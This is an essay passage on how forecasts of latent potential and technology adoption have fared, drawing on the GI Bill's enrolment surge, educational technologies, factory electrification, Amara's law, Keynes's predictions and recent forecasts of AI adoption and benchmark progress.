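Bickerton judged what a rocket could do by the methods he knew. People make a similar mistake when they use college enrolment to judge how many people could do the work, or would want to. Enrolment also depends on fees, entry rules, the number of places and what families expect of their children. A single law can change some of these, and enrolment may then rise well above any previous level even though no one has become cleverer. *Latent potential* is what people or tools could already achieve if existing institutions did not hold them back.

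The best-known test is the American GI Bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 22 June 1944. It was mainly meant to keep millions of returning soldiers from being unemployed, and it offered unemployment pay and loans as well as education. Anyone with ninety days' service could study for a year, and younger men who had served longer could study for up to four. The government paid up to $500 a year in fees when top colleges charged $350 to $450, according to the writer Michael Haydock. It also paid living expenses of $50 a month, or $75 for a married veteran. In *The history of the GI Bill* (Katz, 2015), the historian Michael Gambone says that "no one thought the education provisions were going to be important".

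### What the forecasters expected

In *Measurement and Prediction*, Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues (1950) describe surveys of soldiers by the Army's Research Branch, a group of social scientists. In the summer of 1943, 8 per cent of soldiers thought they would return to full-time school. The researchers expected between 3.5 and 7 per cent to do so without government help, because many of the men with firm plans were married, over 25 or long out of school. They surveyed soldiers again a year later, as the law passed, and gave 8 per cent as their best prediction. Shead's newspaper article, *Ten Per Cent of Army Veterans Want to Be Farmers*, put this at about 600,000 men. Time's *Education* (1956) reports that some people had expected even fewer veterans, about 500,000, to use the programme.

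Two university presidents worried about quality instead. According to The Harvard Crimson, James Conant of Harvard wrote that he did not expect a shortage of students. He feared that the formalities of a four-year course would drive the ablest veterans to get jobs, leaving the colleges with "the least capable among the war generation". Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago predicted "educational hobo jungles" full of men who couldn't find work. He thought colleges would neither reject nor expel them, because each one brought in government money.

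By 1 February 1945, only 12,844 of 1.5 million discharged veterans were in school under the G.I. Bill, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *A Hasty Prediction For the G.I. Bill*. In August 1945, the magazine ran "The G.I.'s Reject Education", for which Stanley Frank had interviewed patients at two veterans' hospitals. Frank noted that only 23.3 per cent of the troops had finished high school, and concluded that education had been free but not popular. But many of these men had been teenagers in the Depression, when a family that kept a son in school lost the wages he could have earned.

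Frank's numbers were correct, but the veterans discharged by then were also a poor sample, because they were the least likely to study. The country was still at war, so the Army was keeping most of its young men, and factories were hiring. Stouffer and colleagues found that 3 per cent of the men leaving the Army in July 1945 had definite plans for full-time study, compared with 13 per cent of those still serving in the United States a month later. The difference was not significant among men of the same age and education.

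### The rush to college

By November 1945, 88,000 veterans were in college, and by 1947 there were more than a million, almost half of all American students. Harvard had 173 veterans in the winter of 1944–45 and 3,981 by spring 1946, according to *Conant Cited 'Flexible Planning' as Crux Of College Accommodations for Veterans* in The Harvard Crimson. Over the life of the G.I. Bill, 2.2 million veterans went into higher education and another 5.6 million into high school or vocational training, according to *The G.I. Bill, Higher Education and American Society* (Batten, 2011). Together they made up 51 per cent of all veterans.

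Colleges turned away thousands of veterans in September 1945 and thousands more the next February because they had nowhere to house them. At the University of Illinois, 300 men slept in double-decker beds in an old gymnasium annex. So even on the crowded campuses of 1946, enrollment understated how many people wanted to attend.

The veterans also did well. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *War College*, the University of Minnesota dismissed 35 of its 6,010 veterans for poor grades in spring 1947, a twentieth of its usual rate. About a quarter of veterans left without a degree, a much smaller share than among civilians. Conant changed his mind within two years and called the veterans the best students in Harvard's history.

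This record has ordinary explanations. The veterans were older, and about half were married. The armed forces had already rejected men who failed tests of literacy and intelligence, and Batten notes that soldiers under 25 had entered with 1.1 more years of schooling than the population average. Colleges that earned money from each veteran may also have been slow to fail them, as Hutchins had warned. These explanations do not justify Conant's forecast, because he was writing about these same men and knew how old they would be. Hutchins was closer to the truth about the trade schools that opened to collect fees. By 1948 veterans had spent an estimated $500 million of public money on fraudulent courses, including some that promised a professional degree in seven months.

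### How wrong was 8 per cent?

The wartime survey found that 8 per cent of the men expected to study full time soon after leaving the Army, and another 18 per cent planned to study part time. The 51 per cent who did study include men who took an evening class or trained on the job at any point in the next twelve years. People who retell this story usually compare only the 8 per cent with the 51 per cent, which makes the Army's forecast look more than six times too low.

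| What is compared | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time study soon after the war | 8 per cent in 1944; at least a million men in December 1945 | About 1,175,000 at the end of 1946, or 7 per cent of the 16 million who served |
| College at any time | 8 to 12 per cent of Army veterans, full time, in 1945 | 2.2 million, or 14 per cent of all veterans, some of them part time |
| Any study or training | 26 per cent, full time or part time, in 1944 | 51 per cent |

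The forecast in the first line was about right, and the one in the last line was too low by half. The guess of 500,000 was much worse. However, the outcome in the first line is a count on one day, and many veterans started later or had already left.

Following individuals gives better evidence of what went wrong. The Research Branch asked men leaving the Army in July and December 1945 about their plans, then wrote to them two to four months later. In the July group, 4.9 per cent had planned full-time study at least tentatively, and 7.4 per cent were by then in school or definitely planning to enrol. For December the figures were 8.9 and 10.0 per cent. The totals are fairly close largely because the errors cancelled out. Almost half of the July men who had planned to study were doing nothing about it. Nearly two-thirds of the July students and prospective students, and two-fifths of the December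 ones, had not planned to study when they left.

Soldiers had answered as if studying would cost what it always had. In October 1944, fewer than a fifth of white enlisted men in the United States knew three basic facts about the new benefits, and even among those with definite plans to study, only a third did. Stouffer and colleagues had warned in their original report that more men would probably study once they heard about the money. Soldiers' expectations for themselves mattered too. Frederick Lapides, from a working-class family in New Haven, assumed he would work in a factory all his life, like his father, and recalled, "I never thought I was college material." He went to Rutgers on the GI Bill and became a professor of English. If an Army researcher had asked him during the war whether he planned to study, he would presumably have given an honest no.

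In December 1945, Congress made the benefits more generous. By January, more than two million people were unemployed, so taking a job was less tempting. Stouffer and colleagues thought that without the extra money, enrolment might have been no higher than the number with definite plans. They also thought it would have been far higher if eight million people had been out of work, as several leading economists had predicted. Like the energy agency's main scenario for solar power, a survey of intentions estimates what will happen if nothing important changes, but this forecast was about a law that was itself an important change.

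Conant understood this, writing that there was a vast difference between what a young man at war thinks he will do when he returns and what he then decides. But he assumed the difference would go the other way, with men who planned to study taking jobs instead.

### Would they have gone anyway?

Historians question the legend of the GI Bill with good reason, because college was already growing before it. The number of bachelor's degrees quadrupled between 1920 and 1940, according to History News Network's *The New GI bill is drawing attention to the 1944 law*. The war had also interrupted or postponed about 1.4 million student-years of college, so a rush to enroll was certain once it ended.

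In 1946 and 1947, the Educational Testing Service asked veterans at sixteen colleges whether they would have come without the law, and 80 per cent said yes. Sceptics also cite a 1951 estimate that only 446,400 veterans went to college because of the law. That is exactly a fifth of 2,232,000, a standard count of veterans in college, so the estimate is probably based on the same survey and isn't separate evidence. But in a 1998 survey, 54 per cent of veterans who had used the college benefit said it was what made college affordable. Veterans in both surveys had to imagine life without the law, and those surveyed in 1998 were doing so fifty years later.

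Economists have tried to avoid such questions by comparing men who were more and less likely to have served. John Bound and Sarah Turner estimated that war service and the benefits together raised college completion by close to half. If a fifth of the veterans who went to college did so because of the law, it raised veterans' attendance by a quarter. Either would be a large effect for one law, though much smaller than the one in the legend.

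The earlier trend would have been a better guide to enrolment than the soldiers. American colleges had about 600,000 students in 1920 and 1.5 million in 1940. Continuing that percentage growth gives about 2.4 million for 1950, and Vanderbilt University's *Democracy's Proving Ground* (2012) puts the real number at nearly 2.5 million in 1949. I would not give trend extrapolation too much credit, because the veterans raised enrolment only temporarily. By 1951 most of them had graduated, and enrolment had dropped to about 2.1 million, well below the trend.

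Ability can also be estimated without looking at enrolment. In 1947 a commission appointed by President Truman used results from the Army's classification test, which millions of recruits had taken. It concluded that at least 49 per cent of Americans could complete two years of education beyond high school, and it called for 4.6 million students by 1960. Time reported Hutchins's scornful reply that the commission believed "vices can be turned into virtues by making them larger". Colleges had fewer than 4 million students in 1960 but passed 4.6 million about three years later. The commission's figure was a target, not a forecast, and test scores can't show whether all those students were learning much. But the scores were a far better guide to how many students would enrol than anything based on existing enrolment.

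### Learners whom the law left out

John Rankin, the Mississippi congressman who chaired the House committee on veterans, saw no need to give Black veterans the same benefits as white ones, according to Humanities' *How the GI Bill Became Law in Spite of Some Veterans' Groups* (2014). The law gave them the same benefits on paper, but Rankin worked to have the states administer the money, and Southern states barred Black students from white colleges. Black colleges were overcrowded and turned away thousands of applicants. Bound and Turner later found that the benefits substantially raised the schooling of Black men from outside the South but did little for those who had to study in the South.

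A forecaster who took Black enrolment in the South in 1947 as a measure of demand or ability would have repeated Frank's mistake, even though fees were no longer the obstacle. The Army already had some evidence about ability. During the war it sent about 300,000 recruits who could barely read, Black and white, to special units that tried to bring them up to fourth-grade level in about eight weeks. More than four-fifths succeeded, and instructors saw no great difference in learning between Black and white recruits. Fourth-grade reading is far below college level, but the Army taught many of these men in two months what the country's public schools had not.

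### Three machines that were going to change schools

In the same century, enthusiasts for new teaching devices made the opposite mistake. In 1913 Thomas Edison told a New York newspaper that books would soon be obsolete in public schools, because film could teach every branch of knowledge, and that "our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years". Edison sold films and projectors, so he had a financial interest in the prediction. In 1923 schools still used books, and film eventually became an occasional teaching aid.

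Edison was roughly right that film could teach, though he was wrong about its adoption. In December 1942 the Army tested *Prelude to War*, a film explaining why the country was fighting, on recruits at three training centres. They remembered even minor facts about the subjects it had stressed.

Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher, ran some of the first computer lessons for schoolchildren. In 1966 he predicted in Scientific American that within a few more years, millions of schoolchildren would have a personal tutor as well informed and responsive as Aristotle. His programs then drilled children in arithmetic over telephone lines, and they helped some children a good deal, especially in Mississippi, where ordinary schooling was weak. But in 1984 American public schools still had only about one computer for every 125 pupils, and those computers couldn't tutor the way he had predicted. Suppes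 had underestimated how long it would take to develop good enough machines and get them into schools. Sixty years after his prediction, chatbots can do much of what he described, though researchers are still testing how well pupils learn from them and some school districts have banned them.

The third wave came from universities. In autumn 2011, 160,000 people signed up for a free online course in artificial intelligence that Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig taught at Stanford. About 23,000 finished, and more than 200 got perfect scores. Thrun often pointed out that none of those with perfect scores was a Stanford student. In 2012 he told Wired that in fifty years the world would have only ten institutions of higher education. The New York Times called 2012 the year of the MOOC, or massive open online course.

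Thrun's forecast is for 2062, so nobody can check it yet, but the early signs were poor. In 2013 San José State University tried courses from his company, Udacity, on its own students and some local teenagers. It suspended the trial after most of them failed, and Thrun admitted that Udacity had "a lousy product". Harvard and MIT ran their own free courses, and only about 3 per cent of the people who registered in 2017–18 finished. This figure exaggerates the failure, since registering cost nothing and about half of those people never opened the course. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46 per cent finished.

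### Why schools did not adopt them

Larry Cuban, a historian of education and former schoolteacher and superintendent, described a repeating cycle in *Teachers and Machines* (1986). Reformers announce that a device will transform teaching. Researchers find that pupils learn about as much from it as from a teacher, or somewhat more. Then surveys show that hardly any teachers use it, and the reformers blame the teachers.

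Cuban thought the teachers usually had good reasons. A teacher with thirty children in a room has to keep order, cover a syllabus and deal with whatever goes wrong. Chalk and textbooks help with all of this, are always available and don't break down. A film had to be ordered in advance, might arrive in the wrong week and needed a projector that someone else was using. On this account, teachers adopt technology that solves their own problems, as they did with the blackboard, which was once new and spread to almost every classroom. Cuban later studied high schools in Silicon Valley around 1998, where computers were plentiful and the surrounding culture was very enthusiastic about technology. Most teachers there used computers in class occasionally or never.

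This explains film and radio well but online courses less well, because a MOOC doesn't need a schoolteacher's consent. In *Failure to Disrupt* (2020), which covers these courses, MIT education researcher Justin Reich argued that schools and universities fit new tools into what they already do. Tools that resemble existing lessons spread easily but change little, while unfamiliar ones confuse the people meant to use them. Online courses ended up mostly as a new way to sell professional master's degrees and training.

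Reich also found that free tools tend to help people who already have advantages. In a 2013 survey of people taking the University of Pennsylvania's online courses, 83 per cent already had a degree. Teaching oneself from videos takes spare time, a good internet connection and the habits of a successful student. Reich's third argument was that computers could teach only routine skills because they could mark only routine work, such as multiple-choice answers and short programs. That argument has weakened since 2020, as language models can now comment on an essay or a proof. His other two arguments don't depend on how capable the software is.

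The GI Bill and the online courses both offered higher education without tuition fees, but the GI Bill also paid for rent and food and led to a degree that employers recognised. Professors did not have to do anything new except teach more people. The online courses provided lectures, but learners had to find the time, the money to live on and an employer who would accept a certificate. Observers in 1944 underestimated the learners. Those who predicted the success of film, computer tutors and online courses expected schools to reorganise around a device more readily than they did.

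This contrast rests on a few famous cases, which people remember because the forecasts failed. Educational institutions can also move quickly. American colleges took in a million veterans within about two years, using trailers, army huts and evening classes. They did it by expanding what they already did, with outside funding.

In 2008, the business scholar Clayton Christensen and two colleagues predicted that half of American high-school courses would be online by 2019. The real share was far smaller. Then, in the spring of 2020, the pandemic forced schools to move nearly all courses online within weeks. Most schools returned to classrooms as soon as they could, and test scores fell. These results are poor evidence about well-planned online teaching, because teachers were improvising and families were under strain. But the switch does show that a lack of devices and connections was no longer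 the main thing keeping lessons in the classroom.

Enthusiasts can overestimate latent potential too. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98 per cent of pupils in an ordinary class, a gain of two standard deviations. Suppes's successors have cited this figure ever since as the potential gain. Bloom relied on a few small, short experiments in which tutored pupils also had to master each unit before moving on. A 2020 review of 96 randomised trials of tutoring found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, which would move a pupil in the middle of the class ahead of about 64 per cent of it.

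## Why inventions took longer to change daily life

Factory owners fitted the electric motor into what they already had, much as schools later did with film. Thomas Edison's electric lamp dates from 1879, and motors were probably driving machines in American factories by 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). He was responding to the economist Robert Solow, who had written in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David pointed out that someone in 1900 could have said much the same about electricity.

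### A motor in place of the steam engine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove everything. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how belts connected it to long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. More belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole plant.

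The first electric factories replaced only the engine. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found a single motor driving 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This was sensible, because the mill could draw its power from a dam some way upriver, but it didn't change the work itself.

Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could remove the shafts altogether only when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called *unit drive*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why removing them saved so much. Walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafting, so a company could put up a light, single-storey building. It could also place machines in the order in which materials passed through them and alter one department without stopping the others. Most of the savings came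 from the new layout rather than from cheaper power.

Electric motors supplied less than half of one per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Their share rose to about 5 per cent in 1899, 11 per cent in 1904, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Homes were also slow to adopt electricity, and only 3 per cent had electric light around 1900, according to Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

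According to figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 per cent in the next ten years. *Total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

The delay had several causes. Owners had no reason to scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked, and some old plants kept their shafts until the 1960s. Electricity was expensive at first, and its real price fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, compared with 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, one industry at a time.

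Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. David and Wright think the surge needed both electrification and higher wages. They found that industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, which suggests electricity mattered, but the two changes came so close together that nobody can neatly divide the gains between them.

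### What a forecaster could have seen in 1900

A forecaster in 1900 would have expected too little of electricity if they judged it by its effects, because it had barely changed factory output or most people's homes, and too much too soon if they judged it by its capability. David called the second mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of old age, because people who make it see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles on the way to it.

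Adoption was a better guide than either. An S-curve that passes through 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, reaches 50 per cent in about 1916, only a few years early. The calculation uses two rounded figures and was made by someone who knows the answer, so it doesn't prove much, but a forecaster in 1905 could have done it. David also showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark, so the forecaster would have had grounds to expect the largest productivity gains after about 1916.

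David used the story to argue that it was too early to give up on computers. He seemed right for a while, as American output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, but growth then slowed to about half that rate. He had been careful not to predict the surge, because he thought one historical parallel could not show how the next technology would spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity had spread more broadly through the economy than information technology, and that the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era.

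### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran a Californian forecasting organisation called the Institute for the Future, is credited with the best-known summary of this pattern. *Amara's law* holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but also quotes a similar "modern maxim" that the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider printed in 1965. Amara regarded it as an observation, not a law, according to a colleague whom the writer Matt Ridley quotes in Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*

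Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers an economic explanation. In the short run, inventors overlook dull obstacles such as purchasing rules, training and users' habits. VideaHealth sold dentists software that finds cavities in X-rays, but the coloured overlay won them over because they could show it to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. In the long run, people overlook how many separate changes will add up. Digital music needed compressed files, licences, payment systems and phones before streaming could replace the record shop, and no single company planned all of these changes.

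A simpler explanation is that people expect adoption to follow a straight line when it follows an S-curve. For example, a forecaster in 1883 might have expected electricity's share of factory power to rise from zero by the same amount every year.

| Year | Actual share | Forecast rising 1 point a year | Forecast rising 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | About 5% | 16% | 32% |
| 1904 | 11% | 21% | 42% |
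| 1919 | Just over 50% | 36% | 72% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 46% | 92% |

The first forecaster expects too much until some time after 1904 and too little by 1919, as Amara described. The second expects too much throughout. So Amara's law depends on both the S-curve and how excited people were at the start.

People usually support the law with examples. The American military nearly cancelled GPS several times in the 1980s, as Rodney Brooks recounts in MIT Technology Review, and the system now guides aircraft and helps to synchronise the electrical grid. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. But both of these examples are technologies that succeeded. In a 1951 forecast quoted on danwang.co, Popular Mechanics predicted a personal helicopter small enough to land on a lawn. That forecast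 is still too optimistic after seventy-five years, which is surely long enough to count as the long run.

The law also doesn't define how long the short run lasts. Ridley guesses that people expect too much for ten years, get it about right at fifteen and expect too little by twenty. But electricity took longer than that, and anyone can make the law fit such a case by changing where the short run ends.

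The first half of Amara's law has better evidence than the second. The failed market forecasts Schnaars studied were mostly too fast, but among forecasts that came true, Mullins found no bias toward being too fast or too slow. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested forecasts that extended past trends in technology. It found no significant bias up to eleven years ahead, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than predicted, which is the opposite of what the second half of the law suggests. However, these forecasts were mechanical projections of how technologies improve, while Amara was talking about the effects people expect technologies to have on the world. A fair test would need a large set of old forecasts about effects, including those for technologies that failed, and nobody seems to have assembled one.

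### The 1990s as seen from 1893

A smaller collection of predictions does exist. Before the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 prominent Americans to describe life a century later, and newspapers printed their answers early that year, according to World's Fair Chicago 1893's *Fair of the Future* (2024).

The forecasters' arguments about transport were mostly about trains. Charles Foster, the Treasury Secretary, expected electric trains to run at 100 miles an hour and travel from New York to Chicago in seven or eight hours. George Westinghouse, who had made his name with railway brakes, thought such speeds would never be profitable. He expected a steady 40 miles an hour and a journey of a little over twenty hours, as APS's *Today Then* (1995) reports. Westinghouse was much closer, since the train still takes about twenty hours, but most people now fly. John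 Ingalls, a former senator, foresaw people crossing the continent by air within a day, but in airships. None of the 74 forecasters seems to have mentioned the petrol-driven car, according to American Heritage's *Predicting the Present*, although Karl Benz had patented his in 1886.

The forecasts for the home were better. Foster expected cheap electricity to run household conveniences and lifts, and the merchant John Wanamaker thought everyone would be able to afford a telephone. A critic named Octavus Cohen described a "telephote" that would let well-off families see and hear the city's entertainments without going out.

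The preacher Thomas De Witt Talmage thought cancer and tuberculosis would become as easy to cure as influenza, and that living to 150 would not be unusual. Doctors can now cure most cases of tuberculosis, but they do it with antibiotics, which none of the contributors imagined.

The forecasters were least accurate about how people would live together. The political activist Mary Lease said three hours would be a long day's work, according to Mental Floss' *21 Predictions for 1993 from 1893*. The union leader Terence Powderly expected labour unions to disappear because nobody would need them, and thought nobody would be very rich or very poor. Yet he made a respectable forecast of population in the same letter (*Prediction of What the World Would Look Like in 100 Years*). By his figures, the country had grown from 3 million people to 63 million in a hundred years, and growth at that rate would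 have given 1.3 billion by 1992. He predicted 300 million, and the real number was about 257 million.

So the group expected too little of cars and medicines, and far too much of society. This fits Wise's finding that forecasts of a technology's effects are less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. The support is weak, because nobody has scored all 74 answers for accuracy and reviewers quote the most striking ones. Many of the contributors probably did not try very hard either, and Powderly was limited to six hundred words.

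### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes (1930) also predicted a three-hour day, in a more serious forecast than Lease's. Writing in the middle of a depression, he asked in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* what economic life would be like in a hundred years. He blamed part of the trouble at the time on "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought this would pass. His forecast of a four- to eightfold rise in living standards has held up well. By the late 2010s, output per head was already more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and more than five times in the United States.

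Keynes also thought people this rich would hardly need to work. He suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly to satisfy people's habit of working (quoted on the website For Work / Against Work). With a few years left before 2030, this forecast will plainly fail.

Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour week, well below what the American trend implied. The average full-time week in the United States fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another fall of 22 hours would give 25, and another fall of the same percentage would give 32. The percentage extrapolation comes close to the roughly 31 hours that British workers now average, judging by the figures in AIER. Keynes instead started from what higher productivity would make possible and assumed people would choose it.

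People did take more leisure, though much of it came after they had stopped working. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, calculated that the time a person in Britain could expect to have for leisure and housework over a lifetime rose by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011. This was more than Keynes would have expected, because people live longer and spend many more years in retirement. They also have to save for those years, which makes it harder to work only fifteen hours a week before then. Keynes was right that leisure would increase, but his forecast of a fifteen-hour week was still wrong. More free time in retirement does little to help parents while they are working full-time and raising young children.

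Others blame inequality. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, published by Project Syndicate, argues that the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. That may explain why poorly paid people cannot afford to work less, but many highly paid people could afford it and still work long hours. Work has also become more pleasant. The Roots of Progress cites the economist Robert Gordon's estimate that the share of American jobs that were "disagreeable", including farming, manual work and domestic service, fell from 47 per cent in 1910 to 3 per cent in 2009. In 2015, reporters looking for people to compare with Keynes's forecast found a psychotherapist and a professor who said they worked at least fifty hours a week.

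### Was change faster before 1970?

Gordon is better known for arguing that American daily life changed faster between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes a typical household of 1870 that carried water and fuel in and waste out, and depended on horses. By 1970 nearly every home had electric light, running water, a flush toilet, a refrigerator, a telephone and a television, and most families had a car. Many of these changes could happen only once. The share of American homes without complete plumbing fell from about 45 per cent in 1940 to about 7 per cent in 1970, which left little room for further improvement.

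The productivity figures also support this. David reports estimates that total factor productivity, adjusted for the quality of workers and equipment, grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. This slowdown is hard to reconcile with the belief that progress always accelerates.

Growth from 1966 to 1989 seems to have been slower than in previous decades, even after correcting for progress that the statistics may miss. They are slow to count better products and leave out most of the value of free ones. An official commission estimated in the 1990s that American consumer inflation had been overstated by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make real growth look too low. David added all of this to the figure for 1966 to 1989 and still got only 1.14 per cent, below the earlier rate. This comparison favours the later period, because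 it assumes that the earlier statistics did not understate growth. They surely did, since no measure of national income includes the value to a family of its children surviving.

Child survival also shows how much the answer depends on the measure. About 175 of every 1,000 American babies died in their first year in 1870, about 20 in 1970 and between 5 and 6 in recent years. The fall before 1970 saved far more lives, but the death rate has fallen slightly faster in percentage terms since then, by about 2.6 per cent a year compared with 2.2 per cent. Gordon's argument is about how different daily life feels, so the number of lives saved is probably the better measure for it.

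Another reply is that Gordon looked only at the United States. Many families in China and South Korea got piped water, a refrigerator and a telephone after 1970, and their lives changed faster than American lives ever had. This matters to a claim about how fast human life is changing, but it doesn't refute Gordon on American inventions, because these families were largely catching up with inventions that already existed.

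The economic historian Joel Mokyr disputes Gordon's pessimism about the future, arguing that better scientific instruments, including computers, keep enabling discoveries that earlier generations could not make. Gordon expected American output per hour to grow by about 1.2 per cent a year until 2040. Output per hour in business has lately grown much faster than that, but his forecast covered the whole economy, where productivity usually grows a little more slowly. The forecast period has fourteen years left, so it is too early to tell who is right.

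### Will AI take as long?

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make an argument about AI that resembles David's about electricity. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can check and its performance on open-ended ones. If so, a company with many open-ended tasks would have to keep people in charge of them, and would gain less than AI's test scores would lead people to expect.

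The latest productivity figures are consistent with this. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (November 2026). That is faster than the 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, but about equal to the average since 1947. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". But concluding from this that AI will never matter much would repeat the mistake of judging electricity by its effects in 1900.

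People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. More than a billion people use AI four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light twenty years after Edison's lamp. The personal computer and the internet are fairer comparisons. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20 per cent after two years, and the personal computer had reached about the same share after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

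Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2025 that such comparisons ignore how much people use a technology and what it costs to start. A computer was a large expense for a family in 1984, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The objection is strong. In a later survey by Bick and colleagues, workers reported that AI saved them time equal to about 1.4 per cent of all working hours, including the hours of people who didn't use it. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into extra output, the gain would have been hard to detect in statistics that vary by more than that from year to year. Use has grown since, and the models can do far more, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

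There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay than forty years for AI. A company doesn't need a new building to use AI, and it can replace last year's model in an afternoon. Unlike the dynamo, AI can also help with the reorganisation, for example by rewriting old software. Where machines and buildings have to change too, progress may be as slow as before. Brooks noted in 2017 that new factories still used a type of controller introduced in 1968, and that one manufacturer aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

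If the way companies organise work limits the gains from AI, recently founded companies that designed their work around it should be pulling ahead of older competitors that use the same models. The history of factory electrification suggests roughly this, because the big gains went to owners who could start with an empty site. If new and old companies gain equally little, it is more likely that the models cannot yet do enough of the work.

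## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

For about ten years, people have been writing down dates and probabilities for what AI systems will be able to do. Many of those dates have now passed, and most of the forecasts for them underestimated what the systems could do.

### Test scores and surveys of researchers

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a contest to predict AI's best scores on four *benchmarks*, or standard tests. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best system then solved about 7 per cent of these problems, and the forecasters expected 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. At the end of June 2022 a Google model called Minerva scored 50 per cent, close to the score forecast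 for three years later.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the forecasters expected the best model to score 57 per cent by June 2022, but it scored 67.5. Their forecasts were closer on the other two tests, and slightly overestimated progress on one of them, which measures how well image-recognition systems withstand deliberate tampering.

Steinhardt then compared several groups' forecasts for 2023. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website that tracks its members' records, did best, and its level of uncertainty was about right. Forecasters chosen for their past accuracy on other subjects did worst, and again underestimated progress.

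In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander checked their answers and was at first impressed. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six later. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it could. The only outcome he found outside their 90 per cent range was that no program had yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

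That verdict now looks too favorable. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2066 AI would prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and AI did so about forty years before that date. The forecast wasn't yet due in 2023, so it couldn't be counted against them then.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different people. By early 2023, nine of the milestones had happened sooner than the new median dates and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat poker champions in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

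Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with whatever delay sounds right for a task of that difficulty, regardless of the year in which they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's date moved back by three years. The wording of the questions also affected the answers a great deal. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but to do so in every occupation only by 2138.

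The score of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the researchers' forecasts than it seems, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander marked it. The eight extreme misses are stronger evidence, since well-calibrated researchers should have had at most about three among 32 milestones. However, one product caused five of the eight, and people asked when a machine will do something it already does may assume the question means something harder.

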